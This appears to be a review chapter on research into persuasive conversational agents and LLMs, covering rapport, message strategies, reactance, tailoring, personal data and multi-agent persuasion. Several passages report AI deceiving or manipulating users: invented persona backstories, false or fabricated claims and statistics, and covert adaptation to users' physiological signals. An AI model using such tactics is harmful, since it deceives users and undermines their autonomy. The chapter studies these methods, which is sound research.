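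Research on human sources gives some reason to expect credibility to affect persuasion. Schulman and Bickmore cite a study by Jones and colleagues (2003) in which people reported more positive intentions and behaviour when messages about exercise came from a credible source and stressed the benefits of exercising. The doctor's fellowship provides similar but weaker evidence for virtual humans, since it changed both his rated competence and people's intentions only slightly.

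### Relational agents

Timothy Bickmore, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, has spent much of his career building agents that try to form a relationship with the user. He calls them relational agents, and defines them as computer programs or devices designed to build and maintain long-term social and emotional relationships. They use several techniques that people use with one another:

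- Small talk covers safe subjects such as the weather.
- Empathy means responding to how the user feels. If the user says they are tired, the agent says it is sorry to hear that before it mentions exercise.
- In self-disclosure, the agent says something about itself and usually invites the user to do the same.
- Continuity means referring to earlier meetings. HealthExec's *The computer will see you now* describes an agent that greets a discharged patient with "We met in the hospital just before you went home".

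By early 2019, researchers had published at least 43 studies of how an embodied agent's behaviour, looks or language affects its relationship with users. They found a range of features that improve the relationship, though some studies had weaknesses in how they measured outcomes or reported statistics.

To measure the relationship, Bickmore borrowed the idea of a working alliance from psychotherapy. An alliance consists of a personal bond between therapist and client and their agreement on the goals of treatment and the tasks that will achieve them. Patients with a stronger alliance tend to do better in therapy, which is the main reason for expecting the same with a virtual coach. But that evidence is largely correlational, and patients who are already improving may come to like their therapist more.

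LLMs make relational techniques easier to use because nobody has to write the small talk in advance. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) presents an agent that finds out about a user's concerns before the main conversation, then adopts the persona of somebody from a similar background and describes its own supposed experience of the problem. The paper compares this agent with one that makes a brief, generic disclosure and one that has no persona. Earlier studies it cites found that users were more satisfied with chatbots that disclosed something personal, and more willing to use them again. Neither outcome is persuasion, and inventing a life story to win trust may be deceptive.

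*MATE* (2025) tested how closeness develops as disclosure becomes more personal. People worked through 33 questions with GPT-4o, from shallow to deep, in three stages of about 15 minutes. The agent answered each question as intimately as the user did, and the researchers measured how close people felt to it after every stage. A similar procedure could be a good test of persuasion if some users stopped after the shallow questions and others went on to the deep ones before the agent argued for something.

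### Whether a closer relationship persuades more

Experiments on people suggest that even a slight connection can help. *Persuading Users through Counseling Dialogue with a Conversational Agent* (Schulman and Bickmore, 2009) cites one by Burger and colleagues in which participants were more likely to agree to a stranger's request if they had earlier sat quietly in a room with that person. In other experiments, people were more likely to agree to a charitable request if the person asking had first made small talk or asked how they were.

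Schulman and Bickmore tested whether social talk would help an agent persuade people to value exercise. Their 47 participants met an agent called Elizabeth, either as text on a screen or as an embodied agent with a synthetic voice. About half had only a four-turn introduction. The others had about 20 turns of social talk, in which Elizabeth asked how they were, said she was a couple of years old and asked how they felt about talking to a computer character. Everyone then ranked ten statements about exercise by importance, had a conversation of about 30 turns in which Elizabeth argued for the benefits of exercise, and ranked the statements again. The attitude score could range from 1 to 10, and higher scores meant that people ranked the points she argued for as more important.

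| Agent | Social talk | People | Average attitude change | Rating of the argument (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No | 13 | +0.41 | 6.44 |
| Text | Yes | 12 | +0.20 | 5.99 |
| Embodied | No | 9 | +0.83 | 5.87 |
| Embodied | Yes | 13 | −0.03 | 6.56 |

Social talk made the agent less persuasive. On average, attitudes rose by about 0.6 points without it and 0.1 with it. People who had social talk with the embodied agent rated the argument highest but did not change their attitudes, while the group that rated it lowest changed most.

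The same split between ratings and attitude change appears among individuals. People who felt a stronger bond with Elizabeth gave better ratings to the argument (a correlation of .45), the message (.50) and Elizabeth herself (.47), but had not changed their attitudes more (−.14). Ratings of Elizabeth, which covered her competence and honesty, were also unrelated to attitude change (−.09). A study that measured only ratings would have made both rapport and credibility look like strong causes of persuasion. The correlations are imprecise with 47 people, and a ranking task may be a noisy measure of attitudes, but the results make a strong positive link between either factor and attitude change unlikely.

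In this experiment, one kind of social talk before one persuasive conversation did no good. That doesn't show that a closer relationship makes an agent less persuasive, because the social talk did not reliably strengthen the bond. Schulman and Bickmore suggest that a bond may take several meetings to form, as it does in counselling. One of the women who met Sylvia in the study by ter Stal and colleagues made a similar point: "I barely know her." The social talk also made the session longer and drew attention to Elizabeth being a computer, either of which could have weakened her influence. The embodied group without social talk, which changed most, had only nine people.

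Schulman and Bickmore also think the topic matters. People can decide in a moment whether to give a stranger some change, and a friendly word may persuade them. Exercise affects their own lives, so they are more likely to weigh the arguments. In interviews afterwards, many participants said they had ranked the statements by thinking about their own experience.

Other experiments found that relational techniques help. Schulman and Bickmore cite one by Youngme Moon (2000) in which a computer gradually disclosed more about itself in a text conversation, and users became more likely to buy a product. In one experiment in *Designing Smart Agents to Support Physician-Patient Interactions*, a physician or the physician's avatar spoke either empathetically or impassively. Participants liked and trusted the empathetic speakers more, and were more persuaded by them. Being impassive hurt the avatar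 less than the human physician, perhaps because patients expect less empathy from an avatar. Empathy may have helped because, unlike Elizabeth's small talk, it responds to the matter under discussion.

More empathy isn't always better. In their second experiment with a virtual health counsellor, Parmar and colleagues compared no empathy, empathy in words alone, and empathy in words, facial expressions and other nonverbal behaviour. High and consistent empathy improved people's impressions of the counsellor, but the researchers warn that it may interfere with forming a trusting bond. Self-disclosure had a statistically significant but small effect in *Influence of agent's self-disclosure on human empathy*, where people watched a three-minute video of an agent and then chose whether to lend it money.

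When the disagreement is about facts, rapport seems to add little. *Just the Facts* randomly assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of a conversation with an AI about a conspiracy theory they believed. The conversation reduced belief even when the AI only supplied information without otherwise trying to persuade. Only the version in which it had to persuade without counterevidence had no effect. David Rand, who researches these conversations, told Nieman Lab about another study in which an AI instructed to skip the rapport-building and present the facts worked just as well. Rand expected an openly rude AI to do worse, which would fit the large effect of the doctor's manner.

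A user who wants to exercise more but never gets round to it may already know the facts, so a relationship with the agent could help by bringing them back for another session. Lim tested repeated contact with an LLM health coach. Thirty people each had six five-minute conversations over three laboratory visits. Ten used a text chatbot, and the rest talked to one of two virtual humans. One virtual human made eye contact, smiled while listening and gestured while speaking. The other looked slightly downwards and kept still.

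In the first two sessions, people looked at the livelier coach for 77 per cent of the recorded time and at the still one for 29 per cent. Average reported rapport was slightly lower with the livelier coach (5.07 against 5.60 out of 7), though the difference could easily be due to chance. Looking at the coach may therefore be a poor sign of rapport here, because a moving figure that looks back attracts attention whether or not people feel connected to it. People who felt more rapport were more likely to recommend the coach, but they did not have stronger intentions to work on their health goals.

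Participants found the sessions more helpful over the three visits. The increase was clearer with the livelier coach, but it did not differ significantly between the two coaches. With ten people in each group, a difference had to be about 1.3 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Lim had also asked participants not to share personal information, which ruled out much of the self-disclosure that normally brings people closer.

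None of these experiments made users feel closer to one agent than another and then measured how much the same argument persuaded them. Researchers could test this by having two groups meet the same agent several times, with relationship-building in one group and neutral conversation of equal length in the other. Before the agent made its argument, they would check that the groups differed in how close they felt to it. Afterwards, users should report their attitudes on a different computer, as in Schulman and Bickmore's experiment, because users who have grown fond of an agent may tell it they agree just to be polite.

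## What the agent says and how it adapts to the user

To test a message, researchers keep the agent the same and vary what it says, which is the reverse of how they test credibility. LLMs have made these tests much easier to run, because a line of instructions can switch an agent from citing evidence to telling stories.

The same advice can take many forms. A virtual coach could recommend a daily walk in any of these ways:

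| Choice | What the coach might say |
|---|---|
| Argument and evidence | "Regular walking lowers blood pressure." |
| Emotional appeal | "Imagine being too breathless to play with your grandchildren." |
| Story | "One man began by walking to the postbox. By summer he was walking to work." |
| Question | "What would you enjoy about getting out more?" |
| Small first request | "Could you walk to the corner and back today?" |
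| Polite tone | "You might like a short walk after lunch." |
| Controlling tone | "You must walk after lunch." |

These choices overlap. A story can contain evidence, and a question can be controlling ("Don't you care about your health?").

### Facts, feelings and requests

The largest comparison of message strategies is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with LLMs. The researchers randomly gave the LLM one of eight instructions. LLMs told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Two strategies did worse than simply telling the LLM to be persuasive: moral reframing, which fits the argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in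 which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

Versions of the LLM that made more checkable claims generally persuaded more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between versions, but this figure doesn't measure how much of any one version's effect came from its claims.

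Many of the claims were false. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to be what changed people's minds, though, since an LLM told to make up information was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

The debater and fundraiser experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 18,978 conversations, had similar results. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Listeners were hardly more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false.

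Each claim may strengthen the case a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its claims, which would be the peripheral route. The data can't separate these explanations, so the success of facts doesn't prove that people thought carefully about them.

Facts have less of an advantage when the aim is to get people to do something. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had LLMs ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in all. In the second, a conversation with the LLM raised signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. The researchers compared eight strategies,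 including these:

| Strategy | Rise in petition signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined, with the LLM choosing among them | 23.7 |
| Helping the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Giving facts about the issue | 16.2 |

Of the eight strategies tested, giving facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst at getting people to sign it. Across the versions of the LLM in each experiment, the effect on support was almost unrelated to the effect on signing (correlations of .05 and .18). These correlations are imprecise because one experiment had only 15 versions and the other had eight. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, which makes any relationship harder to detect. It is therefore safer to conclude only that an agent can be good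 at prompting action without being the best at changing opinions.

Foot-in-the-door is an old sales technique that starts with a small request and builds up to larger ones. The reverse, door-in-the-face, starts with a request so large that people refuse it, which makes the next one seem modest. A virtual coach could use foot-in-the-door by asking the user to walk to the corner before suggesting a daily half-hour walk.

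Evidence on emotional appeals is weaker. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people chatted for three minutes with an agent collecting for a fictional wildlife charity. The agent's expressed personality was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional, in eight combinations. Participants then divided a virtual €10 between this charity and one they already preferred. The agent's overall personality did not affect how much they gave to the wildlife charity.

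People trusted the pessimistic agents less and thought them less competent, but tended to give them more. Individuals who trusted their agent more, however, gave more. That correlation doesn't show which agent works better, as with the invented agents A and B. The test of authority was also weak, because only 59 per cent of people in a separate check could tell whether an agent was meant to be authoritative or submissive.

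Moore and colleagues found that appeals to authority were associated with less opinion change in two sets of text debates, while appeals to logic or emotion made no clear difference. They rated the messages afterwards instead of assigning appeals at random, so persuaders may have cited authorities more often when the listener was already resisting.

### Why controlling words provoke resistance

Suppose a user tells a virtual coach that they plan to take the bus to work. One coach replies, "You must walk. Taking the bus is not acceptable." Another replies, "Walking would take you fifteen minutes, but it's up to you." Both recommend walking, but the first also tries to take away a choice the user regards as theirs. Reactance theory predicts that the first reply will make the user feel angry, argue back and want to take the bus more than before. They may take it just to show that they can, even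 if they had been half inclined to walk.

*Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested three styles of advice with 158 people. Participants imagined they were about to do something unwise, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure, and told a chatbot their plan. The direct chatbot answered, "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke", and named healthier foods. The polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third used what the researchers call verbal leakage, appearing to let its disapproval slip out before correcting itself, for example by calling the meal "eh, less nutritious" and then apologising.

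| Style | Threat to freedom (out of 7) | Anger | Surprise | Rated persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.75 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 3.44 |
| Verbal leakage | 2.83 | 2.39 | 2.52 | 3.00 |

Polite advice provoked the least reactance and people found it the most persuasive, although some found it boring. Even the direct chatbot provoked only mild reactance, perhaps because no one was choosing a real meal. The polite messages also tended to make the alternative sound more appealing, so the styles differed in content as well as tone. The study did not measure whether people changed what they ate.

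Giving an agent social cues doesn't reliably reduce reactance to commanding advice. Cox and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with conflicting results. Ghazali and colleagues found that commanding advice about diet provoked more reactance as text than when it came from a robot with nonverbal cues. Roubroeks and colleagues found that when agents gave advice about sustainability, the more social ones provoked more reactance, particularly when they used controlling language.

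Reminding people that they can refuse may help. In a study by Carpenter and Pascual, people found a direct request less threatening when it ended by saying they were free to choose, and they complied with it more than with a plain direct request or a polite one. Such a reminder would be easy to add to a coach's script.

Rudeness can sometimes help, too. Rea and colleagues found that people exercised harder with an impolite robot, and in the fitness trainer experiment by Lucas and colleagues, people's heart rates rose more with negative messages. In both cases people had already started exercising. A harsh tone may make people try harder once they have agreed to exercise, but it may also discourage them from agreeing in the first place.

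Persuasion does not always provoke reactance. In *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents*, four-legged agents tried to influence people's behaviour in three everyday tasks, including throwing away rubbish and using a smartphone. Average reactance ranged from 1.81 to 2.88 out of 7 and did not differ reliably between versions of the agent. However, the statistics imply that the study had only 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a difference.

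In *Impact of Immersiveness on Persuasiveness, Politeness, and Social Adherence in Human-Agent Interactions*, Zojaji, Steed and Peters (2023) measured what people did in response to an agent's request. Each of 66 participants approached a pair of virtual agents 18 times. One agent usually invited them to stand on the far side of the pair. Participants could take the long way round, cut rudely between the two agents, or ignore the request and stop at the near side. The invitations included "Would you like to come here?", "This place is waiting for you!" and "Come here!", and sometimes the agent just pointed.

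Participants accepted an agent's invitation in 54 per cent of trials when they walked around in virtual reality and in 58 per cent when they used a keyboard and screen, not a reliable difference. People in virtual reality felt that the agent respected their freedom more, but this did not make them more compliant. When they complied, they cut between the agents in about a quarter of trials, while keyboard users never did, probably because walking takes more effort than pressing keys. The compliance rates combine all the invitations, so they don't show how much politeness helped. Cox and colleagues cite Zojaji's work as evidence that polite behaviour encourages people to join a group.

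### How an agent tailors its messages

Tailoring means choosing a message to suit the individual user. An adaptive agent does this in a loop:

1. It measures the user, with a questionnaire or from what they have said and done.
2. It chooses the strategy that it expects to work best.
3. It observes the response, such as whether the user goes for a walk.
4. It updates its estimate for that strategy and returns to the second step.

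Suppose six out of ten earlier users went for a walk after a message citing a doctor, and five out of ten after a message saying that their neighbours walk. The coach starts a new user on the doctor message, and they ignore it twice. Adding these failures to the earlier results lowers the estimate for the doctor message from 6/10 to 6/12, equal to the neighbour message's 5/10. The coach then tries the neighbour message, the user walks, and that estimate rises to 6/11. The coach will now favour the neighbour message for this user, although it would have to try the doctor message again occasionally in case the first two failures were bad luck.

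Maurits Kaptein uses the term "persuasion profile" for a record that estimates how strongly one person responds to each of several strategies, such as authority or consensus. An explicit profile comes from a questionnaire like the Susceptibility to Persuasive Strategies Scale, and an implicit one from the person's earlier responses. In a two-week experiment, Kaptein and colleagues (2012) sent 73 people text messages encouraging them to snack less. People cut down more when the messages matched their questionnaire profile than when the strategies were random or deliberately mismatched.

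A user profile is useful for tailoring only if it predicts which strategy works best for that person. If Ana responds more than Ben to every kind of message, but both respond most to evidence, a virtual coach should give both of them evidence, so knowing that Ana is easier to persuade doesn't help it choose. Many studies of susceptibility measure how persuadable people are in general, which is less useful for tailoring.

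Reinforcement learning automates how the agent adapts to the user. The program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each outcome and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. The results depend on what the designer rewards. If the designer rewards a walking coach whenever the user taps "I'll go", it will learn to get more taps, whether or not the user then walks. A coach also interacts with each user only a few times a week, so it has to base most of its estimates on data from other people.

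*Levers* used a related method. It trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a possible reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the LLM drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of open-source LLMs but made their claims slightly less accurate. The model took account of the current conversation but, unlike Kaptein's method, did not build up a profile of each user.

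### What personal data add to an LLM

Vonschallen and colleagues' Knowledge-based Persuasion Model starts with three kinds of knowledge, about the agent itself, the user and the situation. Knowledge about the user can include their personality, interests, emotions and expertise. In the model, all three kinds shape what the agent says and how it says it. This affects what the user thinks of the message and the agent, and so whether the user's attitudes or behaviour change.

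The model helps researchers decide what to vary, but it makes few testable predictions because it doesn't specify which knowledge should have the largest effect, or when. Its first test, the 113-person experiment described earlier, left out the middle step because there is no established way to measure an LLM's persuasive behaviour. In that test, agents without detailed facts about the decision sometimes made up recommendations.

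*Levers* provides the best estimate of how much personal data matter compared with other changes to an LLM. The researchers gave some LLMs the user's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and gave some of these LLMs nine demographic and political details too.

| Change to the LLM | Extra opinion change (points) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Selecting replies by predicted effect, open-source LLMs | 2.32 |
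| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Selecting replies by predicted effect, commercial LLMs | 0.63 |
| Personal data about the user | 0.43 |

The instruction to use facts added about five times as much as personal data did. But an LLM without personal data still adapts, since it reads the user's replies and answers their objections. The 0.43 points measure only what personal data adds to this, so adapting to the user could still be useful.

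The best-known evidence for personalisation is weaker than it first appeared. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents were given the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds of participants agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher when they debated GPT-4 with this information than when they debated a human without it. GPT-4 without the information did not differ reliably from a human.

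It is unclear whether the personal data made the difference. The original paper reported a significant advantage for GPT-4 with the data over GPT-4 without it, but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected advantage is 48.7 per cent higher odds, with an interval from 2.9 per cent lower to 127.6 per cent higher, which is consistent with either no benefit or a large one. The researchers had also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, and personal data may matter more when an LLM has room for only one argument.

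Personal data may also matter more when they bear on the decision itself. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three comparably good stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI matched its style to some people's personalities, framed the argument around other people's circumstances and values, and did both for a third group. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same.

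Framing the argument around the user raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0 to 59.2 per cent, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's recommendation. Matching the AI's style to the user had no reliable effect. Neither affected how correct, trustworthy or likeable people found the AI, although people noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced by the personal framing. An investor's circumstances are good reasons to prefer one stock to another, but a person's age has little bearing on whether a country should keep its nuclear weapons.

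Personalisation can make an appeal less persuasive if the agent misjudges the user. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared personalised, generic and wrongly personalised appeals for donations. Correct personalisation raised donations in one of two studies, while wrongly personalised appeals did worse than generic ones in both. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), personalised debate did worse than plain argument, but a system that mixed personalisation with fabricated statistics did best. Personalisation may therefore work better for selecting and presenting evidence than for replacing it.

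### Adapting to hidden physiological signals

An agent can also adapt to information that users don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual reality headsets each hold four spoken conversations with a chatbot that had no visible figure and argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot's language model, GPT-4 Turbo, received data on the user's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer the user's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about the sensing only after the second conversation.

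Before people learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it received the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Afterwards, this gap shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. People always learned about the sensing halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the drop. Across all four conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

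The experiment doesn't show that the LLM identified people's feelings correctly. The conversations with sensing differed from the others in both the data and the instruction to adapt, and the experiment didn't test an LLM that had the instruction but received someone else's heartbeat. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6 per cent of comparisons when the LLM had both the signals and the instruction, and in 15.1 per cent when it had only the instruction. The signals therefore changed what it wrote, but false signals might have done the same. The LLM also asked fewer questions when it received the signals, so people may have been responding to a more assertive style.

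### Which users are easier to persuade

The clearest predictor of how much a person's attitude changes is how far they already disagree. In *Levers*, people who initially disagreed with the LLM's position moved by an average of 15.2 points, compared with 9.4 for all participants. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern with stocks, even though the people furthest from the AI's recommendation thought its advice less correct. People who disagree have more room to move, which probably explains part of the difference. The pattern reversed for action in the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where signing increased mainly among people who already supported the cause.

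People who know the subject may be somewhat harder to persuade. In an exploratory analysis, Rahman and colleagues found that people with less investment expertise seemed more susceptible. In the experiments with debaters, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable people and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. Of the 14 characteristics tested, only knowledge and initial attitude reliably changed this lead.

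Knowing about AI may not protect people from its influence. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people received advice from an AI assistant about a fictional scenario they had no earlier opinions on. Those who rated their own AI literacy higher relied more on the assistant but did not trust it more.

Average effects also hide large differences between people. Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message and sorted the results into two groups. Forty-four people barely changed their opinions, while the other 40 changed theirs substantially early on and then partly reverted. These may not be two distinct types of person, because the sorting method produces separate groups even when people vary along a continuum.

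### From political debate to health and daily habits

Most of the large experiments used typed conversations about politics, whereas a virtual health coach usually speaks. In the experiments with debaters, an unrestricted LLM wrote an average of 294 words per reply. That would take about two minutes to say aloud, so a talking coach would have to leave out many of the facts.

Many users of a health coach already agree with it, so help with planning may do more for them than another fact. Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?*, tested an LLM that used motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons for change. People who were ambivalent about their diet had stronger intentions to change it after the conversation, although their knowledge had not changed. Because this is a before-and-after comparison, some of the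 increase might have happened without the conversation.

Personal data are probably more useful in health than in politics, because a bad knee or a night shift affects which advice will help. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies in which printed health materials tailored to the reader changed behaviour more than other materials. This supports tailoring the content, but it doesn't show that an LLM tailors content well.

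Direct tests of LLM health coaches are still small. *Bloom* (2025) compared an exercise app with an LLM coach to a version without an LLM in a four-week trial with 54 people. Users of the LLM version enjoyed activity more and believed more strongly in its benefits. Both groups became more active, but the LLM group showed no advantage.

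## Several agents persuading one person

Most of the experiments described so far were dyadic, with one person and one agent. A multi-party conversation has at least three participants, and all but one may be agents. With a second agent, the designer can divide the arguments between two speakers, have one agent visibly change its mind, or have the two agents disagree while the user decides who is right.

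### Roles for a second agent

A second agent can play any of four roles:

- A co-persuader argues for the same thing as the first agent. A virtual doctor recommends a daily walk, for example, and a virtual nurse adds another reason.
- A fellow listener hears the arguments alongside the user and may accept or reject them.
- An opponent argues against the first agent or against what the user wants.
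- A host introduces the speakers, asks the user questions and decides who talks next.

One agent can combine roles. In *Multi-Perspective Persuasion by a Council of Virtual Coaches* (Huizing, Klaassen and Heylen, 2020), a coach called Harm hosted a discussion about losing weight and also gave his own tips. Huizing and colleagues cite an earlier study in which one agent was the quiz master and another helped people guess the answers. People liked the helper and responded more when it took part.

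In *Multi-party, Multi-issue, Multi-strategy Negotiation for Multi-modal Virtual Agents*, Traum, Marsella and colleagues built two virtual humans for trainees to practise negotiating with, each with its own goals. For every proposal, each virtual human calculates how good the outcome would be, how good it could become if everyone did their part, and how far to trust the others. If the outcome looks bad, can't be improved and can't be avoided by changing the subject, the virtual human attacks the proposal. If the flaws look fixable, it bargains, and if it expects to benefit, it argues in favour. The trainee does the persuading, so the system doesn't test whether agents can persuade people, but it shows how an agent that opposes a proposal could come to support it during a conversation.

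### Speaking to the user or to someone else

Two agents can try to persuade a user by both addressing the user, or by having one try to persuade the other while the user looks on. The second method is called vicarious persuasion. Kantharaju and colleagues give the example of televised presidential debates, where the candidates argue with each other but want to win over the viewers. In a survey they cite, 29 per cent of people said the debates had helped them decide how to vote more than anything else. Lawyers in court likewise argue with each other to persuade a silent jury.

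Vicarious persuasion might work for several reasons. Nobody is telling the onlooker what to do, so they may feel less reactance. The agent being addressed can raise an objection that the onlooker shares but would not have voiced. If that agent is won over, the onlooker sees an example of somebody changing their mind. But an onlooker with a different objection cannot raise it, and may feel ignored.

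These possible benefits can occur separately. The persuader can address another agent that remains unconvinced, or win that agent over while also addressing the user. To find out which benefit matters, researchers need to vary who is addressed independently of whether the other agent agrees.

### Why more speakers might help

In a 1981 experiment by the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty, described by Kantharaju and colleagues, people heard three arguments, either all from one person or one each from three people. Three speakers were more persuasive than one when the arguments were compelling, but less persuasive when they were weak. This suggests that any advantage of having two agents address the user may not come simply from agreement looking like evidence, since an extra speaker would then help even a weak message.

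Harkins and Petty concluded that additional speakers make people think more about the message, perhaps because each new speaker renews their attention. In the terms of the elaboration likelihood model, the extra speakers moved people towards the central route. Hearing more arguments cannot explain the effect, because everyone heard the same number. Counting supporters cannot fully explain it either, because that would have made the weak arguments more persuasive too.

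Suppose one virtual coach says that walking lowers blood pressure and a second says that it improves sleep. If the second coach makes people think harder, both reasons should become more persuasive. But if the coaches say that walking is popular and that walking shoes come in attractive colours, the extra thought should make it more obvious that neither coach has a good reason.

It is unclear whether this result applies to virtual humans. The agents in a persuasive system usually have the same maker and may run on the same LLM, so a user could reasonably treat two of them as a single source. Testing the effect would require varying both the number of agents and the strength of their arguments, which none of the agent experiments below did.

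### The film experiment

Kantharaju and colleagues compared a single agent with both arrangements of two agents. Participants read short descriptions of three invented films and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to watch each one. They then watched a 60- to 90-second video in which virtual humans recommended the film they had rated lowest, and rated that film again. They did this once each for comedy, crime and history films. They could not reply to the virtual humans.

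Every video contained six arguments. In the single-agent setting, one agent gave the user all six. In the direct setting, a male and a female agent each gave the user three. In the vicarious setting, one agent gave all six to the other, who listened and appeared to be persuaded. The study also varied the agents' gender and status, giving twelve conditions with 15 to 18 people in each.

| Setting | People | Average change in rating | Reported persuasiveness (out of 5) |
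|---|---|---|---|
| One agent addressing the user | 69 | 0.285 | 2.882 |
| Two agents addressing the user | 67 | 0.413 | 3.028 |
| One agent persuading another | 69 | 0.604 | 2.969 |

Ratings rose about twice as much in the vicarious two-agent setting as with a single agent, and also more than when two agents addressed people directly. Yet people reported being most persuaded in the direct two-agent setting.

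The differences in rating change between the three settings were not statistically significant. Kantharaju and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result a tendency that needs more participants, but they also write that two agents are evidently more effective than one, which is a firmer conclusion than their data support. With just under 70 people in each setting, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation between two settings, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Reported persuasiveness was higher with two agents than with one, but by no more than 0.15 points, and the difference was of borderline significance.

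The study also had no group that rated the films twice without seeing a video. Unusually low first ratings tend to rise the second time even without persuasion, so the effect of the single agent is uncertain.

The agents' status had clearer effects on what people reported. The authoritative agents looked like formally dressed film critics in their late forties, and the peers looked like casually dressed students in their early twenties. People found the authoritative agents more credible, more persuasive and more helpful, but also more forceful. They rated a pair of peers as less credible and less persuasive than a pair of authoritative agents, so adding a second peer did not make up for the lack of an authoritative agent.

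Status also affected how much the ratings changed, but only in combination with the setting. Experts raised ratings more when they persuaded another agent than when they spoke to the user alone, so people may prefer overhearing an expert to being addressed directly by one. This is the experiment's best evidence for vicarious persuasion, although it is one significant result among many tests.

The agents' gender did not significantly affect their credibility or persuasiveness. Kantharaju and colleagues suggest this is because the male and female agents behaved identically. Male participants found the agents more credible and persuasive than female participants did, but also more arrogant and forceful.

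The researchers recruited 282 people from the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower but removed 156 responses, more than half, because people had ignored the instructions or taken part more than once. They then added 79 people from mailing lists. The paper gives the final number as 209, but these figures and the group sizes both come to 205. Removing so many responses can undo the benefit of random assignment if, for instance, one kind of video bored people into careless answers. The paper doesn't give the number of responses removed from each condition.

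Even a significant advantage for the vicarious setting could have arisen either because the user was not addressed or because the user saw another agent agree. The same ambiguity applies to a robot study by Kaneko and colleagues. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, people who watched a humanoid robot persuade another agent changed their liking for a topic more than people the robot tried to persuade directly.

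### A companion that gives in or holds out

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* comes closer to isolating the effect of seeing another agent agree. In it, Rikuo Sasaki and Michimasa Inaba had 480 people in Japan discuss healthy eating in a text chat with a persuader run by GPT-4.1. A quarter talked only with the persuader. For the rest, a second agent called Yuu joined the chat, and the persuader tried to convince it too. These participants took part in the conversation, unlike the onlookers in the film experiment.

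The persuasive conversation had five turns. In the first two, Yuu asked sceptical questions or objected. In two of the groups, the program switched Yuu's instructions so that from the third turn Yuu agreed and talked about changing its own habits. In another group, Yuu stayed unconvinced to the end.

Some participants also had a five-turn chat with Yuu before the persuader arrived. They discussed whichever of exercise, sleep or cleaning the participant had said they were worst at, and Yuu asked questions, sympathised and talked about itself. The table compares each group's change in attitude with that of people who met only the persuader. The values are calculated from the differences between groups that the researchers reported.

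| Yuu's behaviour | Chat with Yuu beforehand | Attitude change compared with persuader alone (points on a five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Won over | Yes | +0.27 |
| Won over | No | −0.16 |
| Held out | Yes | −0.36 |

The best test of Yuu's influence compares the two groups that had the chat. Attitudes changed by 0.63 points more when Yuu was won over than when it held out, a statistically significant difference. When Yuu was won over, people who had already talked with it changed by 0.43 points more than those who had not.

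But no group with a companion did significantly better than people who talked with the persuader alone, and only the group with the holdout did significantly worse. A designer who adds a fellow listener risks making the system less persuasive, and this experiment doesn't show that even a well-designed companion is worth adding. However, with 120 people in each group, it could have missed a modest benefit.

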